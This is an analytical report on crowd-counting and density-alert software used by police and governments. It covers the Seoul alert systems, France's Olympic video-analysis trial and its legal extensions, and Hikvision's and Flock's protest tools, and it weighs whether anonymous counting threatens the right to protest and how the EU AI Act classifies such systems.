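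False alarms matter because most photographs of a real rally are genuine. Suppose people post 1,000 pictures of a rally and 20 are AI-generated. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine pictures will flag 18 fakes and 49 real photographs. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged pictures are therefore real, and a politician who wanted to deny the crowd could cite the detector against any of those 49. A flag is a good reason to ask for the original file, but it is not enough evidence to call a picture fake.

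## How do police and governments use crowd analysis at gatherings?

Police who watch a gathering through their own cameras know where the pictures come from, so they mostly avoid the doubts about crowd pictures on social media. To decide whether to close a street, they need to know in time how many people there are per square metre at its narrowest point.

Software analyzes crowds in Seoul, and it did so in a French trial that began before the 2024 Olympics. Elsewhere, there is much less evidence that police use software to count protesters. The Chinese camera maker Hikvision has offered police a list of protest alarms, but officers may select these manually from a menu. The American company Flock has taught police to watch protests on live video, which is not the same as counting the people there.

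### From camera to dispatch

A density alert automatically warns an operator when the number or density of people in a camera's view passes a set threshold. Software counts the people in a zone marked on the picture and divides by the zone's area. If the result stays above the threshold for long enough, the system shows the operator that camera's view. The operator decides whether the danger is real and, if so, calls someone who can send officers, close a street or ask people to leave. A drone can also supply the pictures, but the software must then recalculate the area whenever the drone moves.

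A lower alert threshold gives more warning but causes more false alarms. An alley 40 metres long and 4 metres wide has an area of 160 square metres, so 320 more people raise its density by two people per square metre. If 40 more people enter than leave each minute, that takes eight minutes. An alert at four people per square metre therefore comes eight minutes before the density reaches six, and an alert at two comes sixteen minutes before. But an alert at two might go off every Saturday night, and operators who dismiss it every week may also dismiss it when the crowd is becoming dangerous.

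The size of the zone also affects the measured density. If 480 people crowd into one half of the alley, the density there is six, but the average for the whole alley is three.

An undercount is more dangerous here than in an argument about turnout. Software that misses one person in five shows four people per square metre when there are five, so the alert comes late. Some programs also miss more people as the crowd gets denser, as the counter built on SAM 3 did with the Hajj videos.

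Police and transport companies want alerts because they have far more cameras than people to watch them. The French state railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official review of the French trial. If one camera in a hundred raised one false alarm a day, those operators would have to dismiss 700 a day.

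None of these steps requires identifying anyone, but police can add identification tools to several of them. They can run facial recognition on the live video, or keep the recording and search it later. An operator who receives an alert can zoom in on one person. If the control room also has number-plate readers, officers can identify people through their cars. A camera placed for counting may be poor at recognising faces, because a head seen from high up is only a few pixels wide, but a camera with a powerful zoom can do both.

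### Seoul after the Itaewon crush

The best argument for density alerts is the October 2022 disaster in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul, where 159 people died when a crowd surged in a narrow alley during Halloween celebrations.

Within two months, officials in Mapo, another Seoul district, had written density thresholds into a manual for its busiest areas. According to Smart City Korea's notice on Christmas and New Year safety, *서울시 성탄절·연말연시 안전관리 강화* (2022), staff watch the cameras more closely at two to three people per square metre. At four to five, the district calls out its emergency team and informs the police and fire services.

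Seoul's city government announced a wider system in October 2023. Software connected to street cameras counts the people in an area and alerts the ward office's disaster safety team when it detects a large crowd, according to The Star's *Seoul to adopt crowd alert to avoid repeat of Halloween tragedy* (2023). Daum's *Seoul to implement alert system to manage overcrowded areas* adds that the city government, the fire department and the police also receive the data. The city planned for 909 cameras in 71 places. South China Morning Post's *South Korea Halloween crush* describes a drill in which about 150 volunteers jostled in an alley and filed out past a police barricade.

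Some of these systems also warn the crowd directly. Asia Business Daily's *Mapo-gu Installs 'AI Crowd Density Analysis System' in Hongdae* explains that electronic street signs in Hongdae, Mapo's main nightlife area, display the crowd density measured by the software. Asia Business Daily also describes a district system with double-sided signs seven metres above the ground. At its "Severe" stage, speakers on the camera poles tell people to disperse, and the system automatically contacts the city's disaster room, the police and the fire service. Unlike an alert in a control room, a sign lets people avoid a full street before any officer arrives.

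There is little evidence about how well crowd analysis works. The most direct evidence comes from the first Halloween weekend after the Itaewon crush. In the early hours of 29 October 2023, the crowd in Hongdae's club district twice reached 50,000, about double the usual number, and there were no serious accidents. Asia Business Daily's *Halloween Late Night 50,000 Gathered in Hongdae* credits AI crowd management in its headline. But the district, police and fire service had also sent 1,710 people, one for every 29 visitors, and officials had opened a new walkway among the clubs, so any of these measures could have kept people safe.

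Fatal crushes are also rare, so a quiet night is weak evidence that new measures prevented one. If one crowded night in twenty would end in a serious accident without those measures, the other nineteen would still pass safely.

Seoul could get better evidence from its own records. A log of every alert would show how long staff took to act and whether the density then fell. Reviewers could also check a sample of recordings for dangerous moments the software missed. With hundreds of cameras running every weekend, these checks would produce useful results long before anyone could measure a change in deaths.

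Even without such a study, the safety case is fairly strong. High density kills people in a crush, and a camera above an alley can show density rising when the people inside can't tell. But the South China Morning Post reports that people blamed the Itaewon disaster on a lack of preparation, which a camera can't fix. An alert can save lives only if the people who receive it have officers nearby and a plan for moving the crowd.

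Seoul is still adding to the system. Spill's *Seoul to deploy AI technology to monitor expressways, crowded stadiums* reports a plan to combine cameras with lidar, which maps a space in three dimensions using laser pulses, at the city's World Cup Stadium. Lidar can measure a crowd without photographing anyone's face. Software would sort crowd density into four risk levels and put evacuation warnings on the scoreboards. The article announces the plan but gives no results.

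Seoul's cameras count people, and they could count protesters as easily as clubbers. But officials presented the system as a way to protect people from accidents, and none of these accounts shows the police using it to estimate turnout at a protest.

### The French trial and its law

France tested density alerts under a law written for the 2024 Paris Olympics, and an official committee evaluated them. Several cities, including Nice and Marseille, had already bought video-analysis software, although its legality was in doubt. After serious security problems at the Champions League football final near Paris in May 2022, a government delegate and a Senate inquiry recommended a legal basis for software that counts people and detects crowd movements.

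Article 10 of France's law of 19 May 2023 allowed real-time analysis of video from security cameras and drones, initially until 31 March 2025. It applied to sporting, recreational and cultural events that were especially exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety, but not to political demonstrations. The analysis could cover the venue, its surroundings and the public transport serving it.

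A decree then named the eight things that the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- too high a density of people
- a fire starting

The law banned facial recognition, other biometric identification and any link to other databases of personal information. It also allowed the software to produce only alerts, so although the software had to estimate how tightly people were standing, it couldn't give the police an attendance figure.

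A human operator had to stay in control throughout, and nobody could make a decision about an individual or begin a prosecution based on an alert alone. Because the analysis had to happen in real time, investigators couldn't run the software on old recordings to find a suspect. The Comité d'évaluation points out that an alert raised for safety reasons could still incidentally lead the police to an offender.

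A prefect, the state's representative in each department, had to authorise every use. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld the article in 2023 but ruled that a prefect must end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply. The law had allowed prefects to do this but had not required it.

### What the French evaluators found

The committee included members of parliament and specialists in data protection, technology and civil liberties, as well as representatives of the police and transport companies that used the software. Its members visited control rooms from March 2024, when the Paris police first tested the system at a Depeche Mode concert. Wintics supplied the software for the Paris police, SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP. A rival, Videtics, supplied Cannes, the only town that took part. The findings are therefore mostly about Wintics's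 software.

The committee judged separately how well the software detected each kind of event and how much the alerts helped the people receiving them. Its verdicts on seven of the eight were:

| Event | Detection | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden area | Generally satisfactory | Higher |
| Going the wrong way | Generally satisfactory | Higher |
| Too many people | Generally satisfactory | Limited so far |
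| Crowd movement | Uncertain | Limited so far |
| Abandoned object | Uneven | Limited so far |
| Fire starting | Very poor | Limited or very uncertain |
| Person on the ground | Very poor | Very uncertain |

Crowd density was among the things the software detected best, but the alerts rarely gave police information they needed. The software as a whole led to only a handful of interventions on the ground. This was partly because the Olympics were a bad place to test it. Police, soldiers, private guards and volunteers were everywhere, so somebody was usually near the crowd already. The Paris police also had only about four months to calibrate the software, and they used it sparingly during the Games. The committee found it more useful at ordinary concerts and matches.

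"Generally satisfactory" is also weaker than it sounds, because the committee had trouble measuring how often the software missed something. An operator can check an alert by looking at the picture, but finding a missed event means watching all the video that produced no alert. Suppose the software raises 20 density alerts in an evening and 18, or 90 per cent, are correct. If it also missed 30 dangerous moments, it caught only 18 of 48.

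Results also depended on calibration. Someone has to decide how many people are too many for each camera's view, because a threshold that suits a wide station concourse will not suit the top of a staircase. The committee noted that the system didn't show operators what had triggered an alert, which makes a wrong threshold harder to notice.

The committee concluded that the trial did not infringe civil liberties in its design or operation. This conclusion applied only to a small trial with strict limits, and the committee also discussed the fear that it was a first step towards more intrusive systems. It found that the public had received too little information. At the start of the Games, the police did not promptly tell the committee about some of the sites where they were using the software, including the Palace of Versailles, though they were more open later.

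The ban on facial recognition applied to the trial's software but not to all police use of video in France. In December 2024 the data-protection authority, CNIL, gave the interior ministry and six towns formal notice to correct their use of Briefcam, a program that searches recordings. CNIL found that police did not generally use Briefcam's facial recognition, but it had learned of one criminal investigation in which they did. A separate part of French law allows investigators to analyse recordings under a judge's authority. Footage of someone who walks past a camera in the trial may therefore still be available to an investigator using a different program.

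### How a fifteen-month trial reached 2030

The trial lapsed on 31 March 2025. Parliament had tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council ruled in April that the extension had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill. La Quadrature du Net, the campaign group that most persistently opposes the software, cites the ruling in its *Contribution extérieure* (2025).

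Members of parliament drew different conclusions from the evaluation. A 2025 Sénat summary said the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping or dropping the system, but gave several reasons to continue the trial, including the enthusiasm of the police and transport companies. In *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, Dumortier (2026) stressed that neither the parliamentarians nor the committee thought the software had contributed significantly to security at the Games.

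Both readings are fair. A poor test justifies another trial only if the new one measures what the last one couldn't, such as missed events and the time that alerts save. Running the same software for longer would mostly get people used to it.

A law on the 2030 Winter Olympics revived the trial, with a new end date of 31 December 2027. The Senate passed the law's final text on 5 February 2026, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026). By then the software had been without a legal basis for at least ten months.

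Within months, the government proposed another extension in RIPOST, a wide-ranging security bill. A National Assembly committee deleted it in June. In *Amendement n° CL318*, Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026) argued that evaluations had shown that the trial was ineffective. The government restored the extension in July, this time to 31 December 2030, through the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026). Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues in the Green group wanted to keep the 2027 date because no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked.

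The Assembly adopted the final text on 21 July 2026, as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026). On 14 August the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

The new law also lets police use the software around buildings and public places that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious danger, either permanently or in exceptional circumstances, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The interior minister will decide which places are on the list. Permits used to last a few weeks, but they can now last three months, and the authorities can renew them for as long as the threat continues. The group fears that this will make the surveillance almost permanent, and points out that officials had already found a sufficient risk at Taylor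 Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain football matches.

The change matters for protests even though the law's stated purpose is still safety. The government's amendment extended coverage from sporting, recreational and cultural events to "events" in general, and gave an international political summit as an example. A joint committee of the two chambers then negotiated the final text, so the amendment is better evidence of the government's intentions than of the law's exact wording. Another amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, would have barred the software from political, trade-union and protest gatherings, but it did not pass.

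Adding places to the list could also extend monitoring to demonstrations without anyone deciding to do so. If the minister listed a large Paris square because tourists gather there, the same cameras and density threshold would apply to a union march that ended there. The government's amendment left the ban on facial recognition in place. But a list of places can't exclude demonstrations the way the original trial did, by naming the kinds of event it covered.

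### The people counter for Victoria Park

Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD) runs an innovation portal where suppliers offer technology for government use. One entry, EMSD's *High Density People Counting Solution*, proposes counting everybody in Victoria Park, the site of the 2011 candlelight vigil and the traditional starting point of the 1 July march. The supplier, SPU (Hong Kong) Limited, would point a camera at every football court and put others on the Central Library and the park's swimming pool. Software in the cameras would count the people.

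The supplier claims in its listing that the software can count more than 500 people in one image and does not capture faces or identify anyone. The claim about faces is plausible, but it applies only to the software. The cameras' owner could later connect them to a different program.

Five hundred people per image would be enough for an ordinary afternoon but far too few for a vigil. The 2011 crowd covered about 42,000 square metres at just under two people per square metre. At that density, 500 people fill about 250 square metres, so the cameras would need about 170 separate views to cover everyone. The actual limit may be higher than 500, but the design looks better suited to managing a busy park than to settling a dispute over the size of a demonstration.

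The entry is labelled "Trial Project" and describes an "expected outcome". It includes no installation date, test results or count from the park, so there is no good evidence that anyone installed the system. It does show that a supplier offered the government a crowd counter for the city's best-known protest site. The authorities have banned the annual vigil there since 2020, so the system might never have counted a vigil even if it was installed.

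### Hikvision's protest alarms

Hikvision sells Chinese police a cloud platform called Infovision IoT, which the company advertises as a way to ease heavy workloads and share data. IPVM, a surveillance industry research publication, and the *Guardian* found that a technical guide to the platform included alarms for protests. At least nine alarm types relate to protest. Silicon UK's *Chinese Police Utilise Tracking Feature In Hikvision Software* lists some of them, such as "gathering crowds to attack state organs", "gathering crowds to disrupt order in public places" and "gathering crowds to disrupt traffic order".

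The guide gives several ways for an alarm to begin, including a call to the police, "discovery on duty" and "equipment alarm". It doesn't show that a camera detects a crowd and sets off one of these alarms. The types of alarm also include theft, pornography and the trafficking of women and children, which no camera could reliably recognise from a street scene.

Charles Rollet, a researcher at IPVM, said officers on duty could themselves report an incident as a "503" event, which could then trigger an alarm for the rest of the department, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hikvision's software reportedly allows police to track protesters*. Like a police radio code, this kind of alarm speeds up the response to a protest, but it involves no counting.

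The term "equipment alarm" could also cover a camera's density alert, which would start the same process automatically. The software would detect only that many people were standing close together. A queue outside a shop and a protest outside a government office can have the same density, so someone would have to choose the label, or the system would have to assign it by location. A location rule would be simple to write, but it would often be wrong if it treated any dense crowd outside a government building as an attack on state organs.

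The guide is good evidence that Hikvision built a product that let police classify a peaceful gathering as an offence against public order. It doesn't show how many forces bought the platform, how often officers used the protest categories or what happened to the people involved. Rollet said the alarms raised serious concerns about freedom of assembly and religion. Hikvision declined to comment, so it has not said whether any of the alarms can start automatically.

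### Flock and police drones in the United States

Flock is best known for cameras that read number plates. It also sells FlockOS, which shows data from those cameras on one screen with data from drones, gunshot detectors, emergency calls and other people's cameras. *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* (Koebler, 2026) describes a 2025 webinar in which the company showed police how to use FlockOS at planned events, including parades, firework displays and protests.

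Caity Peak, a marketing director at Flock, showed her audience a map of Denver and asked them to imagine commanding the police at a No Kings demonstration. In this scenario, an officer could open the response plan, see floor plans of nearby buildings and follow the protest through a park on live video, some of it from inside businesses and government buildings. Traffic data would show when marchers had blocked a road long enough that officers might need to deal with angry drivers. Peak said that watching remotely also avoided having officers on the ground "making it worse, getting attention".

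Koebler's account suggests that Flock taught police to watch the protest, but nothing it describes counts the marchers or measures their density. The traffic data concern the cars that the protest holds up. An officer watching the video might guess the size of the crowd, but this would still be an estimate by eye, made with a better view.

The webinar was also a sales demonstration with an imaginary commander, so it isn't evidence of what police in Denver or anywhere else did. Flock says more than 4,800 cities run FlockOS, but that figure covers every use of the software, not only protests. In the United States, there is better evidence that police used tools to identify people around the No Kings protests than that they used software to count them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that several law-enforcement agencies had searched Flock's number-plate network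 in connection with the protests, and a number plate can be traced to a car's registered owner.

Remote monitoring can sometimes be better for marchers than a police presence. A line of officers can raise tension at a peaceful protest, and a commander who can see remotely that a street is calm has less reason to send one. However, marchers may not notice a camera in a shop as they would a line of officers.

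Drones extend this monitoring to places without cameras. In a drone-as-first-responder programme, police keep a drone ready on a roof or at a station and send it to emergency calls, often so that it arrives before the officers. By February 2026, more than 1,000 US agencies had federal waivers for such programmes. A waiver permits flights, but it isn't evidence that an agency has flown a drone over a protest, let alone counted the crowd.

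However, police who already film marches from above could easily start counting the marchers. The São Paulo researchers count rallies by running freely available software on ordinary drone photographs. A police department could do the same without buying another camera, and the marchers would see no difference.

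## Does counting without identifying anyone threaten the right to protest?

A count by itself poses little threat to the right to protest. The danger comes from the cameras, stored video and police response that go with it. These can make people afraid to join even a legal protest, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

### The case for anonymous counting

The simplest argument for counting is that it identifies nobody. A camera can transmit the total and nothing else, and nobody can trace a marcher from a figure such as 4,000.

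Peak attendance can be counted without identifying anyone, but this is less true of total attendance. Marzani, van Ede and colleagues (2026) explain in *Head Count* that counting people in one place doesn't require identifying them, but counting how many of the same people appear in two places requires recognising them the second time. Their system recognises faces while trying to hide whose they are. Each camera turns a face into a string of bits, corrects small differences so that two pictures of the same person give the same code, and deletes the picture. It then records the codes in a Bloom filter, a row of bits in which each code switches on a few positions, and encrypts the row. A server can estimate how many codes two cameras have in common without decrypting either row.

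In a test on photographs of 130 people, the matching step recognised about 95 per cent of them at one setting, with practically no false matches. The researchers have not tested it on video or larger groups yet. They also warn that anyone holding the unencrypted filters could test whether a known person was there. The customer who asks for the count holds the decryption key, so if the police were the customer and obtained the stored filters, they could probably check a suspect's photograph against them.

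The safety argument is stronger, because protesters can die in a crush like anyone else. But it can win support for much more than counting. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) reports a survey experiment in China in which a government message about caring for the elderly and children raised support for expanding surveillance by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. Support also rose for human patrols, which the message hadn't mentioned.

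Supporters also argue, as Flock did in its webinar, that cameras can replace officers on the street. Some evidence suggests that people mind being watched by machines less than being watched by humans. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, asked 539 students at two Chinese universities about an imaginary housing dispute with their university. Some read that the university was using student informers, some that it was monitoring students digitally, and some that it did not know who was protesting. Reading about informers reduced trust in fellow students by 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and reading about digital monitoring reduced it by 0.6. Informers also damaged the university's standing, while digital monitoring had no clear effect on it.

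An informer is much more intrusive than a uniformed officer at a march, so the comparison probably makes cameras look better than they are. Xu also concludes that digital surveillance can spread quickly because people resist it less.

Finally, counting can give the public a more accurate figure. Choi-Fitzpatrick and colleagues argue that protesters want people to see them, so documenting their numbers serves the public. They used a $1,000 drone, which many campaign groups could afford, and switched on its camera only when it was too high for faces to be recognisable. They acknowledge that an accurate count can hurt a cause by showing how few people came. This may embarrass the organisers, but it doesn't stop anyone from protesting.

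### Police can search the video later

If police keep the video and search it with facial recognition a month later, the camera's original purpose of counting the marchers does not protect them from being identified.

Police identify protesters from cameras, although the known cases don't involve cameras installed for counting. According to ICNL, a group that works on the law of assembly and association, New York police used facial recognition to track a protester to his home. Dozens of officers then tried to force their way in without a warrant because he had allegedly shouted into a bullhorn. Police in Phoenix followed the leaders of a peaceful Black Lives Matter protest for hours with cameras, number-plate readers and drones, waiting for an offence as small as stepping off the pavement. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests* cites reports that Moscow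 police use the technology to arrest people on their way to a demonstration.

Such material also reaches the courts. Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court* (2024) draws on judgments, court records and interviews with activists, lawyers and civil-society organisations. It found that prosecutors had used information from protest surveillance in criminal cases in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas, including at bail hearings. Defendants often couldn't learn how the authorities had collected the material or who had handled it, which made it hard to challenge. The campaign group says that the authorities often presented it misleadingly, and that it was prone to fabrication and to the deletion of parts that would have helped the defence.

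Privacy International opposes this kind of surveillance and interviewed people who had challenged such evidence in court. Its findings are good evidence that the problem exists under very different legal systems, but they can't show how common it is. They also cover all kinds of protest surveillance, so they don't show that anyone's prosecution began with a crowd counter.

Deleting the video immediately would prevent people from being identified from it later, but it would also destroy footage that might clear someone the police wrongly accused or show an officer hitting a marcher.

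Keeping the video away from the police only partly protects protesters. Choi-Fitzpatrick and colleagues stored their raw footage in a Dropbox account and admit that a government could easily hack it. Flying the drone high gave protesters better protection, because a hacker would have found few usable faces in the footage.

Publishing video of a protest creates risks for protesters that publishing only the crowd total would not. In Portland, Oregon, police livestreamed protests on Twitter and zoomed in on individual protesters' faces and shoes. *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance* argues that this exposes people to retaliation from employers and violent militias, and that the US constitution probably requires police to blur peaceful protesters' faces.

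### An alert can help police stop a protest early

A crowd alert can help police break up a protest while it is still small. Suppose a gathering starts with 50 people and doubles every ten minutes. An alert set at 200 people goes off after 20 minutes. A patrol that notices the crowd only when it reaches 1,600 does so half an hour after the alert.

The crowd size that triggers an alert can suggest what the alert is for. A square of 4,000 square metres holds 16,000 people at four per square metre, a density that justifies a safety warning. If only 200 people are there, each has an average of 20 square metres, and there is no danger of crushing unless they all crowd into one corner. An alert at 200 would therefore do little for safety, but it could be very useful for stopping protests.

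The most relevant evidence on whether such technology suppresses protest comes from China and mainly concerns facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news-based records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. They identified contracts between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies, then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, quarter by quarter.

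They first tested whether unrest leads the authorities to buy more AI, and found that when unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. But something else, such as rapid economic growth, could have caused both. They therefore used the weather as an instrument, meaning something that affects unrest but should not affect purchases in any other way. A thunderstorm can change whether people gather on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy facial recognition. This method gave a larger estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38.

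Next they asked whether the purchases reduced unrest. Simply comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading, because the police buy more of it where unrest is common. The researchers instead looked at how strongly unrest responded to weather that usually encourages it. With everything measured in standard deviations, their main estimate was:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × stock of police AI

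The effect was 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock and about a quarter smaller, at 0.69, in one with a stock one standard deviation higher.

The estimate's standard error implies that the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Although the weather is close to random, AI purchases are not, so prefectures that bought more AI may also have tightened control in other ways. The researchers tested for several of these, including police hiring and local politicians' hopes of promotion, and none explained the result. AI bought by public bodies other than security agencies had no clear effect, which makes it more likely that police use was responsible.

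High-resolution cameras did not reduce unrest on their own, but the effect of AI was greater where the police had also bought them. The study selected contracts by supplier, and one of the programs in its software records counts pedestrians at crossroads. Some contracts may therefore have included counting, but the study can't separate the effect of counting from that of facial recognition.

The study also complicates the argument about replacing officers. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks, but having fewer officers on the street did not reduce police control over protest.

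*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, found a similar pattern with different data. Its researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compared the cameras' locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on the number of protests in a city.

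Someone also has to act on an alert. Guo interviewed the neighbourhood agents who patrol Chinese communities and found that many start each month with ten points. They lose one for failing to keep patrol records, but two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action, and losing points can reduce their pay. Complaints were less likely to turn into unrest where there were more agents, but having more cameras made no difference. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes related work by the sociologist Han Zhang, based on 51,611 government contracts. Zhang found that protests became less frequent in cities that used tools such as GPS tracking to check that these agents were doing their rounds.

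None of these studies measured what happens after a crowd alert. They suggest that cameras alone do little to prevent protest, and that identification and agents with an incentive to stop protests do more. An alert is more useful to the police than an unwatched camera because it shows them where to go. If it went to an agent who loses pay when people protest, it could do real harm without identifying anyone.

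### The government may be the only one who knows the turnout

If the government alone can see the live count, it knows whether a protest is growing or shrinking while everyone else has to guess. It can wait for a shrinking crowd to go home, or publish a low figure that nobody else can check. Someone who would join a march of 10,000 might stay at home after hearing that only 3,000 had come.

Xu's experiment supports one part of this argument. On average, the students expected 43.7 per cent of their hall to join the protest. Reading about digital monitoring lowered that expectation by 15.8 percentage points, and reading about informers lowered it by 17.9. Xu's analysis suggests that surveillance put students off mainly by making them expect fewer others to join, rather than by making them trust each other less. The analysis assumes that nothing unmeasured affected both their expectations and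 their willingness to join.

If people care how many others will come, whoever controls the turnout figure has some influence over them. This is a plausible theory rather than a finding, because Xu changed what students knew about surveillance, not about turnout.

Governments can also stop other people from counting. US regulators closed the airspace over Ferguson, Missouri, at the height of the 2014 protests there. Choi-Fitzpatrick and colleagues suggest that this may have been a response to journalists' drones. Whatever the reason, if a flight ban exempts police aircraft, only the police can observe the crowd from the air.

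Publishing the live count would remove much of the advantage, but people would still have to trust the count. They could check it against the pictures, but those may identify marchers. Pictures taken from high up are a reasonable compromise, because a reader can count heads without recognising faces.

### People can't tell what a camera does

A counting camera can look exactly like one that recognises faces. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Did you know this camera tracks your mood?* that typical surveillance signs leave out whether software analyses the video, for what purpose, and who sees the results. A cautious marcher may therefore reasonably assume that a counting camera is recognising faces.

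ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a Brooklyn imam who said people had told him they would pray at home because of a police camera outside the mosque. This is one man's account, but it shows how a camera can keep people away regardless of what its software does.

In the Chinese street-view study, protests were less common within 200 metres of the places with the most cameras, and there were signs that some had moved to between 200 and 400 metres away. The total for the city did not reliably change, but a protest meant for a ministry's doorstep may lose its point if it moves three streets away. It is unclear whether fear of the cameras caused this pattern, since police may also patrol more heavily where they install the most cameras.

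In Xu's experiment, digital monitoring reduced students' willingness to protest by 0.28 points on a 1-to-4 scale where the average was 2.3. The effect of informers was smaller and statistically unclear. But the protest (a complaint to the education ministry) and the monitoring were both online, so the result may not apply to cameras at a march.

The experiment also tested fear of identification. Xu reminded all the students that protesting could bring interrogation and a demerit on their record, and told the comparison group that the university did not know who was taking part. People who believed that a camera only counted them would be in much the same position as that group, so the result suggests that anonymous counting might deter few of them.

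Xu also used a national survey of nearly 11,000 people that was under way in August 2015, when explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people and China sharply increased online surveillance and censorship. People interviewed just afterwards were less confident that they could speak freely or petition the government than those interviewed just before. This evidence comes from real life, but the disaster itself could have lowered people's confidence, and people who feel less confident may still protest.

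Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors*, which is critical of the technology, concedes that there may not yet be extensive evidence of how these tools affect protesters. It adds that many people don't know how widely the authorities use them. People can't be deterred by cameras they don't know about, so secret surveillance may keep fewer people away from protests while exposing more protesters to arrest.

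### The missing experiment

No study seems to separate the effect of counting on protest from the effect of identification. The nearest is Zhang and colleagues' study of how comfortable people are with video analysis. For ten days, 123 people in Pittsburgh went about their lives while a phone app described software that might be in use at the places they visited. Together they responded to 2,328 of these scenarios.

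Participants were not clearly more likely to refuse anonymous counting than ordinary security cameras with no analysis. When the software used faces instead of identity cards, the odds of refusal were 5.5 times as high as for ordinary cameras. One participant called anonymous counting "a good use of the technology".

This is encouraging, but the places were shops, gyms and stations, not protests, and the app told people what the software did. People also objected to anonymous advertising based on characteristics such as race at least as much as to advertising aimed at them personally, and some saw the anonymous kind as profiling. Protesters might likewise object to an anonymous count if they thought the police would use it against the whole group.

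A better experiment would ask supporters of a cause whether they would attend a rally, after randomly giving each of them one of five descriptions of the site:

- no cameras
- a camera that counts people and deletes the pictures at once
- a camera that counts people, with video that the police keep for a month
- a camera with facial recognition, with video that the police keep for a month
- "cameras in operation", with no further explanation

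Comparing the groups in order would show the effect of counting, then of keeping the video, then of identification. If people who read the vague notice answered like those who read about facial recognition, that would suggest they assumed the system would identify them.

The experiment would need about 21,000 people, or 4,200 in each group, to reliably detect a fall from 40 to 37 per cent in the share who attend.

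People don't always do what they tell a survey, so a campaign group could also test whether cameras affect actual attendance. It could hold small rallies in many towns, choose at random which would have a counting camera, and announce the choice in advance. Volunteers with hand clickers would count the crowd in every town, so that attendance could be measured without putting cameras in the other towns.

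### What the answer depends on

The same camera and software over the same square can be almost harmless or a serious threat:

| | Smaller threat | Greater threat |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the video | Nobody, or an independent group | The police |
| How long they keep it | Seconds | Months |
| Who sees the number | Everyone at the same time | Only the government |
| What an alert triggers | Opening exits or slowing entry | Officers ordering people to leave |

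One safeguard doesn't make up for the lack of another. Deleting the video within seconds doesn't stop the police from dispersing the crowd within minutes, and publishing the turnout doesn't stop them from identifying someone from the recording a month later.

Stored video is the best-documented danger, since police already trace protesters from cameras and prosecutors use protest surveillance in court. The evidence on early dispersal is indirect, but dispersal could do more harm because it can end a protest for everyone there.

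The action an alert triggers is also the hardest condition to judge from outside, because clearing a square can be the right response to a dangerous crowd. The crowd's density at the time would help show whether safety was the real reason. An order to leave could save lives at five people per square metre, but preventing a crush is not a believable reason to give one when there is only one person for every 20 square metres.

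## Which rules and safeguards could work?

Rules on protest video and on how police respond to alerts are more promising than rules on counting software. The software is free to download, and the European Union's AI Act barely affects systems that only count people.

### How the EU treats a counter

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a few uses, imposes duties on a list of "high-risk" ones and leaves most of the rest alone. Its ban on live biometric identification applies to police who match the faces or other bodily features of people in a public place against a database. A crowd counter doesn't compare anyone with a database, so the ban doesn't cover it.

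The high-risk list includes remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system belongs in that category if it is meant to identify people, works without their active involvement and compares them with a reference database. A camera above a march easily meets the second condition, and the Commission gives the example of police body cameras filming a demonstration without a particular target. But a crowd counter is not meant to identify people and does not compare them with a database, so it falls outside the category. The list's law enforcement entries cover tools such as lie detectors and predictions of who will offend, but not headcounts.

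AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. A density alert has a safety purpose, but a street camera is not normally that kind of product. Police can therefore probably run a density alert without having to meet any of the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

Adding face recognition changes the answer, as the wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows:

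| What the police system does | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Counts people or measures density | No high-risk duties |
| Follows a red scarf or a number plate | Not biometric identification |
| Searches recorded video for faces in a database | High-risk |
| Matches faces live in a public place | Banned, with exceptions |

The exceptions to the ban allow police to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and find suspects in serious crimes. National law must permit the search, and a court or independent authority must approve it. These searches can take place at protests. The Commission's examples of permitted searches include one for known members of terrorist groups at a "political gathering".

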